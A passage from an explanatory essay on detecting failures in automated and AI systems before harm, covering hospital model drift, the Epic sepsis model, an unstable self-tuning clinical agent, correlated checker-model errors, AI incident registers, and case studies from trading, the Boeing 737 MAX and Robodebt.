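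A more recent study, *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), followed four hospital AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody changed the software. The ranking score below is the chance that a system gave a higher risk to a patient who had the predicted outcome than to one who didn't. The calibration slope shows whether the risks themselves were accurate. It should be 1, and a lower value means that the predictions were too extreme. Each cell gives the values before launch, in the first six months and afterwards.

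| System predicts | Usual wait for the outcome | Ranking score | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Harm within 30 days, from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two systems, the ranking score barely changed in the first six months, but the slope had already fallen by 0.13. This matters when staff respond to every patient whose risk exceeds a fixed threshold, because the software may rank patients correctly and still place the wrong number of them above it.

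An operator can't check calibration without outcomes, but can track missing inputs and late data as they happen. Both increased before or alongside the loss of calibration. This is promising, but Kopanitsa gives no lead time in days and no false-alarm rate. Measurements that worsen over the same two years also tend to correlate, even if none causes another. The study used old records, so it doesn't show whether staff would have acted on a warning.

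### Averages that hide a failure

Epic, an American supplier of hospital records software, built a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). Patients developed sepsis in about 7% of the stays. The model missed 67% of those cases, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

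The sepsis software correctly cleared 83% of the hospital stays without sepsis and was right for roughly 80% of all stays. Software that never raised an alert would have been right for 93% of stays while missing every case of sepsis. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless for a rare condition, and a hospital has to measure separately what share of cases the software catches and what share of its alerts are right.

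The cause of the poor result is less clear. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) blames incomplete and inconsistent patient records at the hospital, but that is the article's own interpretation. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's ranking score was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, but only 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected infection, the score was 0.53, barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy may have come from signs that doctors already suspected infection, in which case it gave them almost no advance warning.

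Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan results come from the older version, so they don't establish how well the current one works.

A rare condition can also cause software that tunes itself to fail. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) at Massachusetts General Hospital studied a group of AI agents. One agent read clinical notes and decided whether each patient had a symptom. The others explained its mistakes and rewrote its instructions to catch more cases if it missed too many, or to reduce false alarms if it gave too many.

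One symptom, brain fog after Covid, appeared in 3% of the notes. Over seven rounds of rewriting, the agent's detection rate for this symptom in a separate set of 200 notes swung between zero and 100%. The agent missed every case in rounds three and six, when its overall accuracy was still 95% to 97%.

If a symptom usually appears in about six of 200 notes, an agent that answers "no" every time is 97% accurate. An operator could notice this failure without knowing the right answers, because zero positive results would look odd. But an agent with 95% accuracy that caught no cases must also have wrongly flagged about four notes, so its number of positive results would look almost normal.

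Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was an extra agent that redirected the process after a bad round. This reduced the swings on the notes available to it, but the result caught no cases of brain fog in new notes. The second was to let all seven rounds finish and then choose the best one. This avoided the collapse, but it selected round one when round two would have done better on new notes, because a handful of cases is too few to choose reliably. The experiment used only 400 notes, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen in working hospitals.

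### Why agreement between models can mislead

An operator who lacks outcome data may ask a second model to check the first. Disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right. Different models often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found in 2025 and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found in 2026.

Suppose two models each choose among four answers and are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong answers at random, about 0.4% of the answers they agree on are wrong. But suppose they are both wrong on the same 5% of cases, and in 60% of those they choose the same wrong answer, as models did on one of Kim and colleagues' sets of questions. Then about 3.4% of their agreed answers are wrong, about eight times what an operator who assumed independence would expect.

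Drift can increase the share of agreed answers that are wrong without lowering the rate of agreement. Suppose a new kind of case comes to make up 5% of the total, and both models give it the same wrong answer. They now agree on 89% of cases instead of 88%, so the monitor shows a slight improvement, but the share of agreed answers that are wrong has risen from 3.4% to about 9%. People could detect the change by checking a random sample of cases without seeing either model's answer.

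### What aviation achieved with near misses

Some failures are too rare to show up in one operator's records, so operators have to pool what they know. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

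In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. The system has since received more than two million reports, and NASA uses them to warn the industry.

The risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of government and industry bodies that studies accident and incident data. Nobody can say how much of that came from reporting, because aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems also improved. Reports also help less when people take a near miss as proof of safety, which they often do when the danger isn't obvious.

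Good records prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These warning signs had been accumulating for more than three years, but the Federal Aviation Administration closed the helicopter route only after the collision.

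The Board could also compare the 15,214 events with about 944,000 airline flights at the airport in the same period, a rate of 1.6%. It got both numbers from flight records, without relying on anyone to file a report. Voluntary reports are harder to interpret:

reports = near misses × share that people report

Suppose an operator has 1,000 near misses a year and staff report 10% of them. A safety campaign halves the near misses to 500 and persuades staff to report 40%. Reports double from 100 to 200, even though the danger has fallen by half. If managers punished staff for the rise, staff would report less and the figures would look better.

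### What AI registers collect

AI has no equivalent of aviation's system. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the three main public registers of AI incidents and found 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, whose editors select and describe each incident. The other 6,129 came from an OECD monitor that groups news stories about AI. The companies that supplied or used the systems reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that the paper examined closely.

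Registers that rely on the press are bound to omit most near misses. Newspapers are unlikely to hear of a bad lending decision, for example, if the lender's reviewer catches it in time. The AI Incident Database added 109 records between February and April 2026, but some describe older events (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), so dividing 109 by three would not give a monthly rate of incidents.

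Several organisations want an approach closer to aviation's. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports calls for a national database where American companies could report AI incidents. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. A duty to report serious incidents would still leave out most near misses, and reports of those are the ones that could come early enough to prevent harm.

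Company filings might fill part of the gap, since American listed companies must tell investors about important risks. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 companies and searched what each company filed over the following 12 months. The filings identified four of the incidents. For three more, they mentioned a related legal consequence without clearly describing the incident. For 278 incidents, the companies gave only general warnings about the same technology or type of harm.

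The companies may have acted lawfully, because they need not disclose an incident that a reasonable investor would consider unimportant. The few they did disclose mostly involved large losses or legal action. The sample includes only incidents that attracted publicity and that the researchers could match to a listed American company, and four companies account for 238 of the 307 incidents. The result therefore can't be used as a disclosure rate for AI incidents in general.

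Allmendinger and colleagues used an easier test. They checked whether a company had disclosed the same *type* of risk before the incident. Companies had done so for 45% of 1,901 incidents. For half of the incidents, the company mentioned the type neither beforehand nor in its next regular filing. Even a disclosure beforehand is a poor early warning, because a company can list the same risks every year without showing which are growing. Disclosure rates also depended on who stood to lose. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media.

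## Case reports from automated trading

A case report uses evidence such as trading records and internal messages to explain how a single failure developed, which public registers and company filings rarely do. Some of the most detailed reports concern automated trading, where exchanges record the time and price of every trade.

A case report can establish how a system failed and the order of events, but not the false-alarm rate of the warning signs. If 50 trading firms keep old, unused code on their servers and it causes a disaster at one of them, investigators will list the code as a warning sign, but nobody will write a report on the other 49. Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the one email that mattered, but its recipients had no particular reason to open it.

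Not all hidden risks produce a warning trend. Exposure had grown for years before the trading losses of August 2007 and February 2018, so there was a trend to observe. A dormant software fault caused the trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012, and it produced no trend.

### August 2007: many funds with similar holdings

In the week of 6 August 2007, hedge funds that picked shares by computer model suffered losses far outside the range their statistics predicted. The finance chief of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Newspapers reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. Yet the American stock market as a whole rose on the first two days of the losses.

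Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short (bets against) those that did better. With N shares, the weight on each one is

weight = −(the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday)/N

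The amounts bought and sold short are equal, so gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market should largely cancel out. The strategy profits when prices that moved too far come back and loses when they keep moving the same way, as they do while a large fund is selling in a hurry.

Before trading costs, the strategy's average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. Meanwhile, more money was pursuing such opportunities. In a commercial database of hedge funds, the average fund of this broad type grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007. A manager who wanted to keep returns up had to borrow more. Khandani and Lo calculated how much borrowing would match the returns of 1998:

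leverage = 2 × average return in 1998 / average return in the current year

Leverage here is the total value of the shares bought and sold short, divided by the fund's own capital. The calculated leverage was about 8 for 2006 and 9 for 2007, compared with 2 for 1998. The strategy was then run through August 2007.

| Date | Simulated return, leverage of 2 | Simulated return, leverage of 8 | S&P 500 share index |
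|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

With a leverage of 8, a fund that kept its positions all week lost about 5.5%, while one that sold everything at Thursday's close lost about 24%.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its shares quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments, which moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then cut their own positions, from caution or because their lenders required it, and prices moved further. Friday's rebound supports this account, because a hurried sale moves prices only temporarily. But Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative. The leverage of 8 is what a manager would have needed to match the returns of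 1998, and nobody measured how much the funds had borrowed.

Outsiders could have anticipated part of this. Anyone with share prices could have calculated the falling returns, and the database recorded the funds' growth, although reporting was voluntary and many of the funds in the headlines were missing. The returns of different kinds of hedge funds had also begun to move together. The correlation between multi-strategy funds and emerging-market funds, for example, rose from 7% in 1994–2000 to 52% in 2001–2007. Outsiders could not see how much each fund had borrowed, how much its holdings overlapped with those of other funds, or which fund would have to sell first.

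These signs could show that a strategy was getting crowded, but not when the failure would come. The implied leverage reached 5.5 in 2003, then fell to 3.0 in 2004. An alarm set at 5 would have gone off more than three years too early, stopped, and gone off again for 2006.

A stress test based on the previous crisis would have shown little risk, because the same simulated strategy came through August and September 1998 almost unharmed, even as the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing. Ordinary volatility was also a poor guide to the risk. Strategies like this one buy what others are selling, which dampens price movements, and managers then used the low volatility to justify more borrowing.

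Khandani and Lo also looked at autocorrelation, the statistic from the drone experiments, but used it to judge how hard a fund's holdings are to sell. When a fund's returns resemble those of the month before, its holdings are probably hard to sell. Among the funds they studied, autocorrelation had mostly been rising since 2000. In another case, the autocorrelation of a natural-gas trade linked to the hedge fund Amaranth crossed its usual statistical limit in April 2006, five months before the fund failed. That would have been ample warning, but one case chosen after the collapse doesn't show how often the same signal appears when no failure follows.

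A shorter warning may have come just before the crash. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), a follow-up based on records of individual trades, concludes that funds were reducing their positions throughout July. Its simulations point to a brief burst of forced selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August. A fund that recognised the first burst would have had four trading days before the heavy losses began. But Khandani and Lo found it only afterwards, when they knew which week to examine.

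It isn't obvious what a fund should have done with such a warning. Selling protects the first fund to sell and hurts the rest. Khandani and Lo suggest that the managers who sold first may have made a sensible decision to borrow less, without realising how many others held the same shares. If every fund had received the warning on the same morning, it could have caused the crash. An agreement among the funds to borrow less would have been safer, but each fund could then have earned more than its rivals by breaking it.

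### February 2018: a product that had to buy as prices rose

The VIX index uses option prices to estimate how much American share prices will move over the next month. Traders can bet on the index through futures contracts. XIV, an exchange-traded note, paid investors the opposite of the daily change in these futures, so it gained when markets were calm. The Bank for International Settlements describes holding such products for the long term as "collecting pennies in front of a steamroller". On 5 February 2018, XIV lost 84% of its value.

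BIS's *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) traces much of the damage to a rule built into the products. Each product's issuer promised a fixed multiple, L, of the futures' daily return, where L was −1 for an inverse product like XIV and 2 for one that doubled the return. To keep that promise, the issuer had to adjust its position every afternoon, and anyone could work out the size of the trade.

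1. A product with assets A starts the day with a futures position worth L × A.
2. The futures return r, so the position is now worth L × A × (1 + r).
3. The product's assets have become A × (1 + L × r).
4. The position it needs for the next day is L × A × (1 + L × r).
5. The trade is the difference between the position it needs and the one it has:

trade = L × (L − 1) × A × r

The trade is 2 × A × r for both L = −1 and L = 2. For example, an inverse product (L = −1) with $1 billion in assets has bet $1 billion against the futures. If they rise by 10%, its assets fall to $900 million while its bet grows to $1.1 billion, so it must buy $200 million of futures. Investors in the two products had made opposite bets, but when the futures rose, both products had to buy at about the same time of day.

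An analyst could have calculated weeks in advance how much the main leveraged and inverse products would have to buy if the futures rose. The products held about $4 billion at the end of 2017. If all of them had an L of −1 or 2, a 10% rise in the futures would force them to buy $800 million. A contract is worth $1,000 times the futures price, so if the futures stood at 12 before the rise, the products would need about 61,000 contracts. The market averaged 590,000 outstanding contracts in 2017. After a 25% rise, the products would need about 133,000 contracts, or 23% of that average, within a short period before 4:15 p.m.

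The purchases also raise the price, which makes further purchases necessary. If each dollar of buying raises the price by a fraction k, the products' purchases add back a share λ of any rise:

λ = 2 × A × k

final rise = initial rise / (1 − λ)

The table assumes that each $1 billion of purchases raises the price by 5%. That figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it.

| Assets of the products | Purchases forced by an initial 10% rise | λ | Final rise |
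|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.1 | 11% |
| $2 billion | $0.4 billion | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| $4 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.4 | 17% |
| $8 billion | $1.6 billion | 0.8 | 50% |

Doubling the assets from $1 billion to $2 billion hardly changes the outcome, while doubling them from $4 billion to $8 billion triples the final rise. The H heuristic is meant to detect this kind of acceleration. At $10 billion, λ reaches 1 and the formula gives no limit to the rise. The hard part was calculating k, which outsiders could estimate from ordinary days, but not for an afternoon when everyone wanted to buy. The futures market had also more than tripled in size since 2011, which probably reduced k while the products were growing.

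The VIX had been rising since the previous trading day, and it rose further on 5 February as share prices fell. Other traders knew that the products would have to buy VIX futures before 4:15 p.m., and at around 3:30 there were signs that they were bidding up the price in advance. At 4:08, 115,862 contracts traded in one minute, roughly a quarter of the market. XIV lost 80% that day, which allowed the issuer to end the product under its terms. It was also possible to work out beforehand what would trigger this, since an inverse product loses 80% when the futures rise by 80%.

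The evidence that rebalancing drove the spike is good but indirect. The VIX rose far more than its past relation to share prices would predict, and more than a model of expected volatility could explain. BIS attributes the excess largely to trading within the options and futures markets, though that excess could include ordinary fear. *Is the tail wagging the dog?* (Maizels, 2018), a Bank of England staff blog post, adds that volatility measures for interest rates and currencies moved much less, which also suggests a local cause, but it links only "some of the rise" to rebalancing.

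The product's size was therefore a warning, available at least five weeks ahead, of how large the forced trade would be, but not of when it would happen. The warning's false-alarm rate is unknown. These products had been growing for years, and an investor who sold at the first sign of danger would have missed a long run of gains. In a briefing the following month, Borio and Shin (2018, *BIS Quarterly Review, March 2018*) described the "illusion of permanent calm" that can come before the largest losses. The traders who acted on the signal that afternoon bought ahead of the products, which made the spike worse.

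### October 2025: forced sales on crypto exchanges

Crypto exchanges have a similar feedback loop in their rules. Many customers trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. A trader can put up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position, so a 10% fall in price wipes out the deposit. The exchange's software liquidates, or closes, the position before the trader loses more than the deposit. Liquidating a bet on a rise means selling, which pushes the price down towards the level that triggers the next trader's liquidation.

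On 10 October 2025, the US government unexpectedly announced 100% tariffs on Chinese imports. Within hours, exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts, according to Garcia Seuma (*Where does the criticality live?*, 2026). When these liquidations alone couldn't cover the losses, exchanges used auto-deleveraging, in which software also closes profitable traders' positions. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports about $2.05 billion of these closures on one exchange, Hyperliquid, with many accounts affected within a single five-minute period.

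*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes that Hyperliquid publishes its autodeleveraging rules and carries them out on a public record. But *Autodeleveraging* (2025) found surprisingly little formal research on how well exchanges like this hold up when their customers have borrowed heavily.

Garcia Seuma's two preprints are the most detailed search for warning signs in this case, but they are one person's work and need independent checking. The first examined seven crypto crashes from 2022 to 2025 for critical slowing down, repeating each test with 39 different settings. Before the October 2025 crash, the autocorrelation of prices rose significantly in only four of the 39 settings. The autocorrelation of borrowing and trading measures, such as the total value of open positions, rose significantly in 16 to 29. An analyst who studied only that crash would have concluded that the warning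 appears in borrowing and not in price.

In the August 2024 crash, by contrast, the autocorrelation of prices rose in 28 settings, while most of the other measures showed almost nothing. No measure gave this signal before all seven crashes. The price signal was missing before two, both of which followed sudden tariff news. Garcia Seuma suggests that a market can't show a slow approach to a crash when the cause arrives within minutes, but two cases are too few to confirm this.

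The balance between aggressive buying and selling became less variable before all six crashes for which there was data. Garcia Seuma compared this drop in variability with changes in 300 ordinary periods, which few case studies do. In four of the six crashes, the drop was larger than in 95% of the ordinary periods.

An alarm set at that level would therefore catch about two crashes in three. But if it had run every day from May 2022 to October 2025, it would also have given about 62 false alarms, or 13 for each major crash it caught. In practice it might do worse, because the study measured the drop up to the start of each crash, and nobody knows in advance when a crash will start. Garcia Seuma accepts that the signal is too weak to warn of individual crashes.

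The second preprint, *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026), estimates λ for these markets. As with XIV, λ is the effect of each forced trade on the price, multiplied by the value of the trades that a given price change forces. It would be a useful early-warning indicator if it rose towards 1 before a crash. λ was often high before crashes, but it was also high during ordinary price falls. Compared with similar falls that didn't turn into crashes, λ was above the typical value in only four of seven crashes, about what chance would produce.

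During the October 2025 crash, λ on Hyperliquid was only about 0.1 to 0.2, meaning that each dollar of forced selling led to another 11 to 25 cents of it. λ was low partly because the exchange's own reserve took over 63% of the forced sales, keeping them off the open market. This evidence suggests that the losses came mainly from the size of the shock, the number of positions exposed to it and the disappearance of buyers, and less from a chain reaction. But the measurement covers only one exchange, so it leaves out any sales that Hyperliquid's falling prices caused elsewhere.

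During the crypto crashes, a given amount of selling moved prices on the exchange Binance 1.2 to 3.5 times as much as before, and Hyperliquid's quoted prices implied even larger increases. An analyst who uses k from a calm week in a calculation like the one for XIV will therefore underestimate λ. In the table for XIV, doubling k at $4 billion of assets would raise λ from 0.4 to 0.8, and the final rise from 17% to 50%.

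### Knight Capital, August 2012: a dormant fault

Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a single mistake in a software update. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by its regulator, the SEC. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

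The fault took nine years to develop.

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, which divided a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The code stayed on its servers.
2. In 2005, programmers moved the part that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded. Without it, Power Peg no longer knew when to stop. Nobody retested it.
3. In July 2012, Knight replaced the old code with new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
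4. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked, and Knight had no written procedure that required it.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. That server sent out millions of orders in response to 212 small customer orders. Over about 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 companies. It ended up with $3.5 billion of long positions and $3.15 billion of short positions, all unintended.

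Between 2005 and July 2012, the dormant code did not affect Knight's trades, profits or error rates. The rule of three doesn't apply to those seven years because the faulty code never ran. A test of the old function in 2005 would have found the defect, and a search for unused code might have found it too. After the update, comparing the software on the eight servers would have been enough to reveal the problem.

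Knight did receive a warning that morning. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the order router and the error, "Power Peg disabled". The first came 89 minutes before the market opened, early enough to investigate or keep the router switched off. The emails reported the fault itself, unlike the indirect signs of 2007. But Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff didn't generally read them, and nobody acted. The SEC doesn't report how many similar emails arrived on ordinary days, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. Ignoring them would be more understandable if staff received hundreds every morning.

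An earlier incident had also exposed the weakness in Knight's controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a line to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether other systems could also send out bad orders. In its review of controls that year, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned.

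Human intervention then made things worse. Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but their screen didn't show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians tried to find the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

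An automatic limit could have stopped the router before anyone diagnosed the fault. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. If the positions grew steadily, they increased by about $2.5 million a second and passed that limit in under a second. A limit that low might have halted normal business too often, since the account also held other trades. But even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, with a loss of perhaps $7 million. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule that requires brokers to have such controls.

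## Case reports from aircraft, welfare and house buying

Knight Capital's staff didn't read a warning in their inboxes. At Boeing and in Australia's welfare departments, some people recognised the danger and wrote it down. Zillow, an American property company, seems to have discovered its mistake mainly from its losses. The Boeing, welfare and Zillow cases, like the trading cases, attracted attention only because something failed.

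### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX burned less fuel than earlier 737s, and existing 737 pilots could fly it with little extra training. Its engines were larger and mounted in a new position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS. When a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one.

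The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. It harshly criticizes both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it relies heavily on Boeing's and the FAA's own documents.

Boeing changed MCAS during flight tests but didn't repeat its engineers' completed analysis of what would happen if parts failed. The engineers had identified false sensor readings as a possible fault but left them out of that analysis. They also judged that repeated activation was no worse than a single one, but MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after a pilot corrected it (FAA, 2020). Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position, so several pushes could leave the pilots unable to hold the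 nose up. Aircraft with this fault began carrying passengers in May 2017, and by March 2019 there were 387 of them.

There were at least three warnings before the first crash:

- By November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond in four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA.
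- In 2016, a Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but didn't pass them on to the FAA.
- On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warning lights afterwards, but not that the crew had needed those switches.

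The third was a near miss the day before the crash. On 29 October the same aircraft took off with a new crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died.

The FAA was in a poor position to spot the problem itself. According to Courthouse News, an Inspector General found that the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft didn't know about changes to the flight-control system, although government staff involved in the flight tests did. The Columbian reports that FAA engineers didn't fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

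### The estimate of 15 more crashes

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself. It also told Boeing to change the software. On 3 December, FAA staff estimated how many fatal crashes to expect if pilots had the new procedure but Boeing never changed MCAS. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives the general formula:

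fleet risk = expected number of faults × chance that a fault leads to disaster × severity

This resembles Srivastava and Sah's formula, except that it counts crashes over the life of a whole fleet. The first term combines the failure rate with the number of aircraft and how much they will fly. The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800. It set the second term at one in 100 because it assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. Severity was close to 1 because the FAA expected a crash to kill everyone on board.

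The estimate was about 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over roughly 30 years, which implies that the FAA expected the fault to occur about 1,500 times. According to The Columbian, a corrective order is required at 0.02 crashes, so the estimate was more than 700 times the threshold. But the FAA had already issued an order, and the formula doesn't determine when to ground a fleet.

The risk over the next few months also looked much smaller than the total. The FAA expected Boeing to finish the new software by July 2019. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, and about 400 were in service on average until July, the estimate implies about a 3% chance of a crash before the fix. At 3,000 flight hours a year per aircraft, that rate is still about 36 crashes per billion flight hours from a single fault, when the usual requirement is no more than one.

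The 3% also depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. The table keeps the expected number of faults the same and changes only that assumption.

| Share of pilots who fail to respond correctly | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Chance of a crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 25% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 75% |

There was little evidence for the one-in-100 figure. Boeing's own test pilot had responded too slowly. Of the two Lion Air crews that had faced the fault, one had crashed and the other had needed help from a passenger who was a pilot. Those crews aren't a fair test of the new procedure, because they didn't know that MCAS existed and the November order was meant to prepare later crews. But a written procedure doesn't ensure a quick response in a cockpit full of conflicting alarms, and pilots do worse when an emergency surprises them. The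 Inspector General later found that the FAA lacked measured data on how pilots react to such situations, HSToday reports.

### Why the aircraft kept flying

Boeing officials defended MCAS to the American Airlines pilots' union in November 2018 by saying that the trained pilot was part of the system, so MCAS didn't depend on a single part. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, took the same view when House Committee staff interviewed him. He said that the FAA had decided the redesign could wait, and that it relied on pilots "to do certain things". Boeing hadn't told pilots about MCAS before the first crash, which weakens this argument.

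An FAA spokesman said such estimates tend to overstate risk because they use the most cautious approach, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. That may be true in general, but this estimate was not cautious in assuming that 99% of pilots would cope.

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the second crash, also defended the decision. According to Aerospace America, he argued that the agency had believed the emergency order was enough. He told Congress that the FAA hadn't known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. In later written answers, he said the agency had known that a faulty sensor triggered MCAS and had already decided to require a design change.

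A review board in Seattle discussed the estimate on 11 December, but Bahrami said he wasn't familiar with its details. The FAA didn't tell the Committee which senior officials knew of it. Only the FAA's Administrator can ground an aircraft, and the National Academies note that engineers have no fixed threshold for recommending that.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes. On 10 March 2019, 97 days after the estimate, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, after a false sensor reading set off MCAS. According to the Inspector General, quoted in Airliner Watch (2023), an FAA engineer then drafted an analysis that put the risk at 13 times the agency's standard, but a lack of detailed flight data kept it from being completed. The FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March, after most other countries had done so. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors,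 activates only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to recover.

The December estimate therefore measured the right danger and came more than three months early. Its false-alarm rate is unknown. The FAA acted on the hazard, but its action depended on the same untested assumption about pilots as the estimate.

### Robodebt

Australia's government adopted the Robodebt scheme as a budget measure in 2015 to save public money by recovering welfare overpayments dating back to 2010–11. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which was neither accurate nor lawful in the way it was used.

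Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only the total for a longer period, and averaging spread that total evenly. Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year and correctly receives $600 a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Averaging makes it look as though she earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, she appears to have received $450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, which adds up to a false debt of $5,850.

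Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady earnings, but it goes wrong for people with irregular work, who are common among welfare recipients. Before Robodebt, staff had used averaging but also checked some cases with employers. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to recipients about the mismatch and left them to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier. If they didn't reply, it could raise a debt based on the average. In 2016 the department automated more of the process, and the number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

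Lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme began, according to the Law Society Journal. The Department of Human Services, which ran welfare payments, set out the idea in a June 2014 minute that didn't mention any legal barrier. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, asked its own lawyers, who replied in November 2014 that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that the department passed this advice on at the time. The first debts followed about eight months after the advice.

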